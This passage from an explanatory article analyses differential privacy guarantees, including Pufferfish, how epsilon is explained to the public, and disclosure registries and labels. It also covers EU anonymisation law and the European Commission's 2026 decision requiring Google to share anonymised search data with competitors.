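Kifer and Machanavajjhala's alternative, Pufferfish, includes the links between records in the definition. The publisher lists pairs of statements that attackers should not be able to tell apart, such as "Anna is ill" and "Anna is well". The publisher also lists the probability distributions that an attacker might believe. For every listed pair s₁ and s₂, every listed distribution θ and every output ω, the mechanism must satisfy

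Pr[M(data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) = ω | s₂, θ].

In Pufferfish, the probabilities cover both the data and the noise. If the attacker's beliefs are on Pufferfish's list of possible data distributions, no output can multiply the odds that Anna is ill by more than e^ε, even through her relatives' records. If the list contains every distribution in which records are independent, Pufferfish is the same as differential privacy with δ = 0.

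A drawback of Pufferfish is that its losses do not always add up over releases. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), which Kifer co-authored, describes mechanisms that leak nothing when run once but everything when repeated. One of them takes data on three patients, each ill with probability one half, and tosses a coin. On heads, it publishes whether the second and third patients have the same status as the first. On tails, it publishes whether the number of ill patients is odd or even.

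Neither output alone changes the probability that any particular patient is ill, so each run has a Pufferfish loss of zero. But suppose one run shows that the second patient's status differs from the first's, while the third's is the same as the first's. Then either the first and third are ill, or only the second is. If another run shows that the number of ill patients is even, the first and third must be ill. On average, it takes three runs to reveal everyone's status. In a related example, Bai and colleagues show that adding similar distributions to the publisher's list does not always prevent this kind of failure.

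Bai and colleagues then worked out which further inequalities a mechanism must satisfy for losses to add up when δ is zero. For every dataset in which Anna is ill, the probability of each output must be at most e^ε times a weighted geometric mean of its probabilities on datasets in which she is well. If the inequalities must also hold after any later processing of the output, each mean has to consist of a single dataset, which gives an inequality of the kind that defines differential privacy. They expect similar results for positive δ but have not proved them.

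They also show how to convert an ordinary guarantee into a Pufferfish one:

Pufferfish ε = b · ε + a.

Here b is the number of entries most closely linked to the secret, and a limits how much the secret can change the log probability of any pattern in the remaining data. Suppose the linked entries belong to Anna and her four relatives, so b = 5, and a = 0.5 for everyone else. A mechanism with ε = 0.1 then has a Pufferfish ε of 1. Three such releases have a total Pufferfish ε of 2, because the penalty a counts only once. If the publisher has underestimated a by 0.3, the true Pufferfish ε is at most 0.3 higher than calculated.

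The conversion lets publishers use any existing mechanism with δ = 0. Bai and colleagues tested this on location check-ins, where each place a person visits depends on the previous one. With a Pufferfish ε of 1, and allowing for 20% errors in the assumed probabilities, they correctly identified a country's most visited type of place 82% of the time. An earlier Pufferfish method, limited to Laplace noise, was correct 39% of the time. In practice, the critics' alternative now relies on differentially private mechanisms too. It still differs in that the publisher has to model how records depend on one another, and reports a larger ε as a result.

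### What a study reveals about people outside it

Some inferences don't depend on any particular group of records. Alice, the smoker in Kasiviswanathan and Smith's example, pays higher insurance premiums whether or not she took part in the study. People disagree about whether she has lost any privacy.

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a disclosure occurs whenever published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than before. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a troubling case, a neural network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if its makers had trained it with differential privacy, anyone could use it on a photograph of a person who had refused to contribute data. Refusing would give that person almost no protection unless they persuaded other people to refuse as well.

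Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes "secrets from you", which a person supplies, from "secrets about you", which others may work out without that person's data. Differential privacy protects the first kind. McSherry suggests that people may have no claim to keep the second kind private, since blocking every such inference would also block scientific progress. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can prevent all such inferences if attackers may have arbitrary background knowledge.

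The disagreement has affected how researchers describe the mathematics. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) calls the guarantees "only meaningful for independent records". *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) is more exact, saying that differential privacy measures the privacy loss from a person's own contribution and by design omits what other people's related data reveals about that person.

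Tschantz and colleagues explain the difference in terms of cause and correlation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Let D be the record that Ada submits and O the published output. Differential privacy with δ = 0 is equivalent to requiring, for every possible population and every pair of values d and d′,

Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D = d′)].

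The symbol "do" means that someone sets Ada's record to a particular value and leaves all the others unchanged. With "do", the inequality holds without assuming that the records are independent. Without it, the formula compares populations in which Ada's record happens to have different values. Byron's record will then tend to differ too, and the inequality can fail. Ada's actual condition can also affect the output through both records, so its effect can be as large as 2ε.

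Under this causal reading, the theorem limits how much Ada's decision about her own record can change the result, a quantity medical researchers would call a relative risk. The reading leaves open whether society should permit an insurer or an employer to act on a study's findings.

Group privacy helps separate the two kinds of inference in practice. At ε = 0.01 per person, removing any 100 people changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e. An insurer's conclusion about Alice would have been nearly as likely without her, her family and her neighbours, so it is fair to call it a conclusion about smokers. Rules on how insurers may use such findings can protect her, but more noise would mainly make the study less accurate. At ε = 8, a publisher cannot make the same argument from ε alone, because one person's record might have determined the result.

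### How the stated probability changes

Suppose a publisher reports ε = 1 with δ = 0 and explains that an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion about Anna can become at most 2.7% sure. The table shows that ceiling recalculated for the cases above.

| Situation | Largest increase in the odds | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One record, independent of all others | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
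| A relative's record always matches hers | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| Other people's data alone would raise the suspicion to 10% | 30 times | 23% |
| Her household of five is ill or well together | 148 times | 60% |
| The same household, with a = 0.5 for everyone else | 245 times | 71% |
| Ten records about Anna | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

The third row covers studies like the one on smoking. The assumption is that the attacker would reach a probability of 10% if a healthy person's record replaced Anna's. Her own record can then multiply the odds by at most another factor of 2.7.

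A publisher can correct for most of these cases by lowering ε. To bring the ceiling back to 2.7%, ε would have to be 0.1 per record for Anna's ten records. For the household of five, it would have to be 0.2 without the extra term and 0.1 with it. But for the inference from other people's data, even ε = 0.01 leaves the ceiling at 10.1%.

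## What organisations disclose and what people understand

A corrected ceiling on an attacker's belief helps Anna only if the hospital discloses enough to calculate it and she can understand the result. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on explaining differential privacy, most of which has tested members of the public. It cites a 2021 study by Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles, which found that ordinary prose descriptions did not convey the guarantee effectively. Metaphors such as a blurred photograph improve understanding but can mislead, and they cannot show what a particular ε implies.

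Daniel Franzen and colleagues (2022) instead tried numbers, in formats borrowed from medical risk communication. These formats can improve comprehension, but people with weak numeracy often struggled. Franzen's team compared the risk to someone who shares data with the risk if nobody collects any data. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) object that people can rarely stop a whole data collection, so they compare sharing with a case in which one person withholds their data and everyone else still takes part. This comparison is also closer to the definition of differential privacy, because it leaves out what a study would reveal about Alice the smoker even without her data.

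### An explanation worked from ε = 0.5

In their example, a company asks employees whether they feel adequately supported by their manager. One employee wants to answer "no" but fears retaliation. The company will add Laplace noise to the number of "no" answers and send the result to the manager. The manager correctly believes that everyone else will answer "yes", so the true count is 1 if the employee takes part and 0 otherwise. Before seeing the report, the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that this employee answered "no".

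The manager's best rule is to suspect a "no" whenever the published count is above 0.5. The probabilities of such a count are

1 − ½e^(−ε/2) if the employee takes part, and ½e^(−ε/2) if not.

For ε = 0.5 these are 61% and 39%, so the employee reads that 39 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe the answer was "no" if the employee stays out, and 61 out of 100 if the employee takes part. These two figures are the false and true positive rates, respectively, of the best membership attack on a Laplace count. The last column of the table gives the manager's highest possible certainty, which is not in the explanation.

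| ε | Suspicious reports if the employee stays out | If the employee takes part | Manager's highest certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 | 98% |

The explanation counts the manager as believing in a "no" once it seems more likely than not. This works when the manager starts at 50%, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Nanayakkara and colleagues give a formula for other starting points, which moves the threshold from 0.5 to

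½ + ln((1 − p)/p) / (2ε),

where p is the manager's prior belief. If p is 40% and ε is 0.5, the odds become 32 and 52 out of 100. The formula applies only if the prior odds are within a factor of e^ε of even, which at ε = 0.5 means a prior between 38% and 62%. Outside that range no report can change the manager's guess. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion about Anna would never cross 50% at ε = 4, so the explanation would give her zero out of 100 in both cases. Yet the attacker's suspicion could rise to 36%.

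The odds also depend on the mechanism. The hospital's Gaussian count with a standard deviation of 2 has ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table's row for ε = 2 would give odds of 18 and 82, but the actual noise gives 40 and 60. If a publisher reported μ, as Gomez and colleagues propose, readers could work out the correct odds.

### What 963 people understood

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the explanation on 963 adults in the United States, recruited through the online survey service Prolific. One group read the odds in words, and a second saw the same words with a grid of 100 icons. A third saw sample reports, with five random counts from a company that had the employee's answer and five from one that did not. Each of these explanations used one of the four values of ε in the table. One control group read the story with no privacy protection, and another read a general description of differential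 privacy without ε.

Two true-or-false questions tested comprehension. The first statement was that the manager was more likely to suspect the employee of answering "no" if the employee had done so, and the second was that the manager was more than twice as likely to. The table gives odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Compared with | Odds in words | Odds with icons | Sample reports |
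|---|---|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | sample reports | 4.68 (3.35–6.54) | 7.56 (5.30–10.77) | – |
| Feeling of having enough information | general description | 1.76 (1.07–2.88) | 1.66 (1.02–2.72) | no clear effect |
| Willingness to share | general description | over 2 (1.41–4.30) | nearly 2 (1.12–3.37) | nearly 4 (2.14–6.57) |

The icon version also did better than the story with no protection, with an odds ratio of 2.36, although the team had expected that story to be the easiest to understand. Sample reports did much worse than that story, with an odds ratio of 0.32, perhaps partly because five reports are too few. At ε = 0.5 the noise is so large that the average of the five counts without the employee's answer would exceed the average of the five with it more than a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence against small samples than against examples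 in general.

Compared with the general description, no explanation made people feel they understood the protection better or made them more confident in their decision. People with better numeracy still scored higher. The questions also only required comparing two numbers on the page, so a correct answer does not show that someone noticed the assumption about the manager's prior belief.

People who saw sample reports were the most willing to share their data and understood the risk least, so a company that wanted as much data as possible would have a reason to explain the risk this way. People were less willing to share as ε rose, with an odds ratio of 0.81 for each unit. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 4, the odds of sharing fell by a little more than half, while the share of reports that would give the employee away rose from 52% to 93%. Some respondents said they would answer honestly whatever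 the risk.

### From interviews to a registry

Nobody can work out such odds unless the publisher discloses the details. In *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan report interviews from 2016 with 11 people at seven organisations, the only ones they then knew to be using differential privacy. One organisation was considering an ε of 1, 2 or 4 per year. Another had a total ε of 0.1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, which its interviewee called "an arbitrary choice".

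Some teams adjusted ε in simulations until the results were useful enough, and others aimed for the accuracy of an earlier system. Only one team put privacy first. It modelled an attacker, chose an ε that would give enough protection, and then checked accuracy, which was higher than needed, so the team could use a smaller sample of the data. Interviewees also struggled to explain their work to colleagues. Theorems persuaded few people, while simulations with sliders worked well. Non-technical staff found it especially hard to accept that an exhausted privacy budget meant no more queries.

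Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed an Epsilon Registry. For each dataset, an organisation would disclose the privacy unit, the ε for each unit, and how information about one person could reach another. It would also disclose how fast privacy loss accumulates, the total loss at which it retires the data, the variant of differential privacy, and its reasons for all these choices.

The list is long because mechanisms with the same large ε can reveal very different amounts. Suppose someone wants to know how many people in a database floss. One mechanism publishes every person's name and flossing habits, and another publishes only the exact total. Neither adds noise, so ε is infinite for both, yet the first reveals far more. Mechanisms with a small ε cannot differ this much, because each must hide whether a person has a record at all. Comparing organisations by ε alone is therefore least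 reliable when their values are large, which is when outsiders most need to judge the protection.

Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would volunteer this information, partly because vague statements carry less legal risk, and argued for a law requiring it. They expected that most of the public would not understand the registry. It was meant to help experts and regulators expose weak protection and engineers learn from one another.

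The registry that OpenDP and its collaborators launched in 2025 implements part of this plan, but it cannot compel anyone to disclose. Dibia and colleagues note that it does not always label the privacy unit clearly, and may record it under a heading such as "scope". Desfontaines's list on *Ted is writing things* includes a deployment in its main section only if the organisation has published both the privacy parameters and the privacy unit, and puts organisations that mention differential privacy without those details at the end. Statistics based on such collections, including the median values of ε given earlier, may therefore miss the weakest deployments.

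### What experts want on a label

A label like the nutrition label on food could put the essential details next to the data. Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 differential privacy experts from 10 organisations in 2024 about what it should contain. The experts named the items themselves, which is why many items drew only a few opinions. The table shows how many experts considered each item important and how many did not.

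| Item | Important for the public: yes / no | For technical users: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| Privacy unit | 6 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
| δ | 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 |
| Accuracy of the results | 2 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Mechanism | 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
| Where the noise is added | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Results of trial attacks | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Meaning in terms of an attacker's error rates | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

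Seven experts said that discussions often overlook the privacy unit. One said that naming it would force companies that advertise user-level protection to admit when they protect only a device. Some experts thought people would want to know whether their data would be useful, but one feared that organisations would use accuracy figures to justify weaker privacy. One expert who supported trial attacks warned that their results often describe the average case and can make the worst case look better than it is.

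Only one expert rated error rates as an item for the label, although all the calculations so far use them. The suggested ranges are also loose, since the experts' guidance treats a true positive rate of 40% to 70% for an attacker, at a false positive rate of 1% to 10%, as a meaningful guarantee. Catching 70% of members while flagging 1% of non-members requires a μ of about 2.9, which is almost the value that Dong and colleagues call "basically non-private".

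The experts disagreed even more about ε. Five considered values up to 4 common or ideal, another saw "basically no privacy" above 10, and another would accept 20 for data with many attributes. For δ, one expert suggested 1/√n for n records and another 1/(n · log n). With a million records, the first rule gives a δ of 0.001, and the mechanism that publishes each whole record with probability δ would expose about 1,000 people per run. The second rule, using the natural logarithm, gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and most runs would expose nobody.

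This makes coloured bands of "low", "medium" and "high", which several experts favoured, hard to defend. The label's online prototype, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, marks ε as non-ideal only above 20, a value that lets the odds grow by a factor of 485 million. Of the eight deployments listed earlier, only LinkedIn's would get the warning. The prototype also uses the shorthand that δ is the probability of a privacy failure. Dibia and colleagues present the prototype as an illustration and have not yet tested it on users.

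Ten of the experts liked the plan for two layers, with a simple summary for the public and technical details one click away. Two wanted a third layer for readers in between, such as demographers.

### What NIST tells evaluators

In the December 2023 draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and colleagues warn that evaluators cannot directly compare two guarantees with the same ε if their δ values differ, or two with the same ε and δ if their privacy units differ. If both ε and δ differ, evaluators can still compare the guarantees when a formula converts one into the other. The final version appeared in March 2025, and NIST describes the changes as making the language more precise.

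The warning about units is essential. The warning about δ is too strict when two guarantees differ only in δ, because the one with the smaller δ implies the other. But it does apply to comparing mechanisms, because a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out the rest of a mechanism's privacy profile.

The draft has sections on ε, on the unit and on comparing guarantees, but none on converting a guarantee into an attacker's success rate. Its summary instead explains the promise as meaning that any harm from the analysis could have happened even without a person's data. That is true when δ is zero, but it can give false comfort, because at a large ε the harm may be far more likely with the person's data than without it.

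NIST's announcement of the final version does not mention a limit on ε or an attack success rate either. Gary Howarth, a co-author of the guidelines, says in it that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". The draft's summary presents the guidelines as a first step towards a standard, which would have to prescribe parameter settings. It also warns that a breach of the raw data would cancel the guarantee, however small ε is.

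The 2018 international standard on de-identification gives evaluators less help. OpenDP points out that the standard defines only the version of differential privacy with ε and no δ, yet lists the Gaussian mechanism, which normally needs a δ. Neither document refers readers to public benchmarks for choosing a privacy budget.

### Patients, engineers and regulators

Different readers need different facts about the hospital's Gaussian count. Anna needs the two odds, 40 and 60 out of 100, and a plain statement of what the observer already knows. The odds should cover everything the hospital plans to publish from her record. If it publishes four yearly counts with the same noise, the odds become 31 and 69. The hospital should also tell her that the counts may reveal something about people like her even if she stays out, and whether the counts will be accurate enough to be useful. Some respondents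 in the workplace study cared about accuracy because they wanted their answers to improve conditions.

Engineers need enough detail to repeat the calculation: the type and amount of noise, the most one patient can change the count, the definition of neighbouring datasets, and any earlier releases. For a trained model, they also need the clipping length, the noise added at each step, the batch size and the number of steps. One expert told Dibia and colleagues that disclosing the clipping bounds might be redundant once the overall guarantee is known. But the success of the reconstruction attack by Hayes and colleagues depended heavily on batch size even when ε and δ were the same, which is a good reason to disclose training settings.

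To compare organisations and check their claims, a regulator needs the total privacy loss per person, proof that the privacy unit is a person, and the reasons for the chosen parameters. The regulator also needs a limit on the share of members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging few non-members. For the hospital, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 can identify at most 0.5% of members from one count and 1.8% from four. Whether a leak of that size makes the data personal is a legal question. Dibia and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out how best to explain such guarantees to legal and regulatory experts.

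## Which kinds of leakage European law counts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so a hospital can share anonymous counts freely and keep them indefinitely. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, data are anonymous if nobody could identify the people behind them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The recital sets no maximum probability of identification, so neither ε nor an attack rate is enough on its own to determine whether data are anonymous.

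### Who might identify whom

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The Board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and consulted on it until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft, identifying Anna means distinguishing her from other people in a way that allows her to be treated differently, even if nobody learns her name. For the data to count as anonymous, the chance of this must be "insignificant" but need not be zero, and it can differ from one holder of the data to another. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone.

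This attacker is weaker than the strong adversary assumed in differential privacy, who knows every record but one. But the Board tells publishers to consider rogue employees, criminals and intelligence agencies where relevant, and cautions them against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper.

The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, not just on average. An attack can count even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must have enough confidence in the result. For example, the Board does not count an attack in which someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff and gets one right but cannot tell which one.

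Under these rules, the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is a better measure of leakage than advantage. An attack that exposes a few members with certainty would matter in law, however small its advantage. An attack that does only slightly better than guessing about everybody may have a larger advantage, but it would rarely give anyone grounds to treat a particular person differently.

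### Singling out, linkage and inference

In Opinion 05/2014, the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, named three risks that anonymisation must address. The 2026 draft turns these risks into criteria.

| Risk in 2014 | Criterion in 2026 | A release fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | No Record Isolation | it contains a unique combination of values about one person |
| Linkability | No Linkage | someone can match a record to information about the same person from elsewhere |
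| Inference | No Inference | someone can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about one person from it |

A release that meets all three criteria is anonymous. One that fails any of them needs further analysis, because a record can be unique without allowing anyone to identify the person.

The EDPB places membership inference under the third criterion. In its example, a supposedly anonymous dataset reveals that Alex's record was in the original data, and therefore that Alex belongs to a rowing club. Knowing that someone is in the data can also make another attack possible. Suppose a table counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and everyone in Anna's group has the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows those three details about her and that she is in the data can infer her diagnosis. In a related example, a research institute relies partly on the fact that nobody likely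 to obtain its table would know who is in it. After a successful membership attack, that would no longer be true.

A conclusion is "meaningful" only if its use could affect the person's rights and interests and it depends on the released data rather than on general knowledge. Learning that Anna is in a disease register would meet this test, but learning that she is in a national census rarely would. A bank that uses old loan records to predict whether a new applicant will default makes no meaningful inference, because the applicant was never in the data. The same reasoning applies to Alice, the smoker whose premiums rise because of a study she did not join.

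When nobody can trace how an inference arises, the Board suggests comparing a release made from the full data with one made without the person's records. If the inference "works in the same way" for both, it does not come from that person's data. This test closely resembles the comparison of neighbouring datasets in differential privacy, but differs in two ways that matter in practice.

The Board's comparison removes all data relating to the person, so a privacy unit of one hospital visit or one stretch of text is too small. Read literally, the comparison for Alice would also remove Bob's messages about her divorce, which a guarantee for each user's own text leaves in place.

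The draft also differs in having no ε. It requires a "significantly different" belief, one on which somebody might act. If other people's data raise a suspicion about Anna and her own record raises it further, only the increase from her own record would count under the draft. That increase is too small to call significant at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 8 it could turn suspicion into near certainty, and a publisher would need other evidence that it does not.

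### When a trained model is anonymous

The Board applied the test to machine learning in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous because it contains only numerical weights. For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

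- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it.

The opinion tells authorities to examine how a developer selected the data, trained the model and documented the process. It lists differential privacy among the techniques that can help, but gives no value for ε. It also lists attacks that developers should test against, including membership inference, attribute inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction.

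Membership inference is less clearly covered than extraction, because it appears in the list of tests but not in the two conditions. Hayes and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to tell that a text was in a model's training data even when the text is very hard to extract. A regulator who looked only at extraction might call such a model anonymous, but one who followed the rowing-club example would also ask whether being in the training data reveals anything about the people concerned.

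In June 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced a project to standardise such tests, called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). Its partners are the national cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital regulation and academic researchers. They planned to spend 18 months building a software library, at least partly open source, to test whether a model leaks personal data.

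Realistic attacks are more relevant to the legal test than to a mathematical guarantee, because the legal test depends on the means that people are likely to use. A standard library of attacks would also make it harder for developers to choose a weak attack and report that it failed. But the EDPB expects publishers to allow for foreseeable technical developments, so an attack that fails today cannot by itself show that a model will remain anonymous.

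### What the singling-out theorem establishes in law

Cohen and Nissim tried to derive a legal conclusion from mathematics. Recital 26 mentions singling out as a means of identification, so they argue that any technique that makes data anonymous must prevent it. They formalized singling out as a game in which the attacker has to describe exactly one person in the data, and found that differential privacy prevents singling out but k-anonymity does not. K-anonymity makes records less precise until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others.

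Their attack on k-anonymity is simple. Suppose a hospital publishes a table of 10,000 patients with k = 5 and many columns. One group of five shares a combination of ranges so specific that a random person would fit it with probability one in ten million. The attacker adds a condition that a fifth of people meet, such as being born on one of 73 chosen days of the year. If birthdays are independent of the other columns, exactly one of the five patients meets it with probability

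5 · 0.2 · 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

An attacker who had not seen the table would match exactly one patient with a description this specific only about 0.02% of the time. A larger k hardly helps, because the attacker's probability of success falls only towards 37%.

This contradicts the 2014 opinion, which stated that singling out is no longer a risk under k-anonymity but only that it "may not" be a risk under differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim therefore concluded that the guidance should change.

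The result for differential privacy holds only under the game's assumptions that records are independent and that the attacker knows none of them. The limit also grows with ε. For the same description and δ = 0, it is about 0.05% at ε = 1 but 60% at ε = 8, which is higher than the success rate of the attack on k-anonymity. The theorem keeps ε fixed while the description becomes more and more specific, so it doesn't show that a particular large ε is safe for a particular dataset.

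Even a small ε would not be enough to establish anonymity under European law. Preventing singling out is necessary for anonymity but not sufficient, because a technique must also be assessed for linkage and inference. Cohen and Nissim also found that a technique can pass their singling-out test for one release and fail it after several. A single exact count is safe in their sense, but a modest number of exact counts can be combined to single someone out.

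The argument against k-anonymity is not conclusive under the 2026 draft either. If k-anonymity covers every published column, the table contains no unique combination of values, so it appears to meet the No Record Isolation criterion. The attacker's description is right 41% of the time, but the attacker cannot tell when it is right. The Board's salary example suggests that such a guess may not count unless something else confirms it. The theorem proves that k-anonymity leaks information that can isolate people, but the legal significance still depends on what attackers can do with that information.

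### The decision on Google's search data

The European Commission relied on k-anonymity in its decision of 16 July 2026, which requires Google to share search data with competitors. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals* calls the case the most detailed example of how a European authority weighs technical changes to data against contractual controls.

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for and click on. Google must first anonymise any personal data without substantially reducing the data's usefulness. Google's dataset, available since March 2024, included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. That rule and a second threshold removed between 90% and 100% of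 unique queries. Only one company obtained a licence, and it took a small sample.

The Commission interprets the duty to anonymise as covering only the person who searched. If Alice searches for Bob's name, the data must not reveal that Alice made the search, but Bob's name may remain. The GDPR still applies to the shared data because it may contain the names of people like Bob. In the Commission's view, technical changes must reduce the risk to a "residual" level, and contracts must then make it insignificant.

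Damien Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to help design the measures, describes the standard in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. The risk after the technical changes is still excessive if an attacker could do any of the following:

- pick a particular person and have a significant chance of finding some of their searches, with high certainty that they are the right ones;
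- pick a search record at random and have a significant chance of identifying who made it, again with high certainty;
- identify a large number of users with high certainty by reasonably simple methods.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) had asked the Commission to specify what "residual" meant in its April draft. These criteria define the word, but without giving numbers for "significant", "high" and "large". They also allow a few identifiable records, which the criteria in the EDPB's draft do not.

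### How the search data changes before release

The technical measures consist of five main steps.

| Step | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| Remove identifiers | Delete account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and exact times, and release the records in random order |
| Remove rare terms | Keep a query only if every name, number and word in it is on a list of terms that more than 50 signed-in users searched for within 13 months |
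| Remove long queries | Drop queries longer than 95% of the unique queries in the same language |
| Generalise details | Check that at least 1,000 signed-in users in the same day share the language, region and type of device; if not, replace the region with the country, and drop the record if the group is still too small |
| Reconnect refinements | Link up to three successive queries if each one refines the query before it |

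The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts 95% of users in groups of at least 29,000, while Desfontaines gives the figure as 25,000.

The 50-user rule applies to parts of a query, not the whole text. Google's method could remove "best climbing gym Vienna 2026" because few people type exactly those words, while the Commission's method can keep it because each part is common. According to PPC Land, the new rule removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries. The 1,000-user minimum applies only to language, place and device. It does not guarantee that 1,000 people could have typed the query, so the wording may still identify one person.

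To limit the remaining risk, the contracts require recipients to keep the data in a separate computing environment, where they cannot combine it with other data. Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services and must delete it after 13 months. They may not try to identify users, and must test any model trained on the data for leaks before deploying it. Independent auditors check the safeguards before a company receives any data and at least once a year afterwards.

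### Why the Commission did not use differential privacy

Desfontaines writes that guarantees against every possible attacker would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility for this use case". The definition shows why. Suppose only Anna has ever typed a particular query, and the mechanism publishes real queries without inventing any. If her data are missing, the query cannot appear, so its probability is zero. The direct limit then gives

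Pr[her query appears] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

With the usual tiny δ, her query would almost never appear, however large ε was. This would remove most of what Google's competitors want, because they can already answer common queries well but lack the rare ones. According to the Commission, between 80% and 90% of queries worldwide over 13 months each came from only one user.

Differential privacy could still protect counts of common searches or a model trained on the data, but releasing individual rare queries conflicts with its definition. The Commission chose to allow that release and accept weaker protection.

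### Google's objections and the two sets of attacks

Google argues that the law requires it to make identification practically impossible before it shares the data, and that contracts cannot make up for any remaining risk. The people who searched are not parties to the contracts. The recipients also have their own search data about many of the same people, and Google doubts that anyone could reliably detect a company that secretly combined the two datasets.

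Its most prominent evidence is an attack on the April draft. In The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist*, Google's Sergei Vassilvitskii reports that a team identified individual users within two hours. The Commission replied that the whole exercise had lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts. It added that they had worked on a week of Irish data without the safeguards the contracts require. It found that Google had chosen worst-case queries and that none of the examples met any of the three criteria for excessive risk. The Commission still tightened the measures by raising the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000 and removing the web addresses of advertisements.

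The Commission's experts tested whether an attacker could work out which queries came from the same user. Linked queries caused the best-known failure of this kind in 2006, when the internet company AOL released search logs that identified each user by a number instead of a name. One user's searches about a local landscaper, a surname and a housing development were together enough to identify her.

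In one test, a language model grouped queries that seemed to come from the same person, and the experts examined the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. None of the correct groups directly identified anyone. In another test, the experts measured how often an attacker could link queries correctly. For moderately similar queries in a group of 1,000, the success rate was as low as 10%, and for dissimilar ones it was close to guessing. Google pointed out that the report gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical mistake. The correction does not overturn the finding, because linking very similar queries reveals less than linking dissimilar ones. However, five groups are a very small sample for ruling out identification.

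Google and the Commission were testing different claims. A few confirmed identifications by Google would disprove the claim that the technical measures protect everyone, but would not show how common such cases are. The Commission tried to measure how often an attack succeeds, and its results give little information about the most exposed users. Google has not published its method, so its examples are hard to assess. Both sides also had a stake in the public debate. Google paid several people who responded to the Commission's consultation, and the clearest public defence of the measures comes from the Commission's adviser.

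### Critics and defenders

Olejnik objected in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk* that the April draft would expose people's queries to companies they knew nothing about and could not control. The final decision restricts access to established search engines and well-funded newcomers, but it still gives users no say. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon also criticised the April draft in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*. Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer had earlier argued that a large ε offers almost no guarantee. The Commission's practical rules offer no general guarantee at all, so its approach depends even more on whether its tests considered the right attacks.

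Wolters Kluwer's legal comment on the final measures, *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, welcomes the stronger safeguards but doubts that they meet the GDPR's standard. It notes that a query made up entirely of common words can still be unique in the world.

Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) replies for the defenders that many harmless queries occur only once because language is so varied, and that a query's uniqueness does not reveal who typed it. The article argues that the GDPR requires assessing the whole arrangement, including contracts and audits, and cites *EDPS v SRB* in support.

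The defenders are right that uniqueness and identifiability are different, and the EDPB takes the same view in its draft. Their reliance on contracts is harder to defend, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. It allows contracts only to complement technical measures, and expects such safeguards to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. For the few people who remain identifiable despite the technical measures, anonymity therefore depends mainly on whether recipients obey their contracts and auditors notice breaches.

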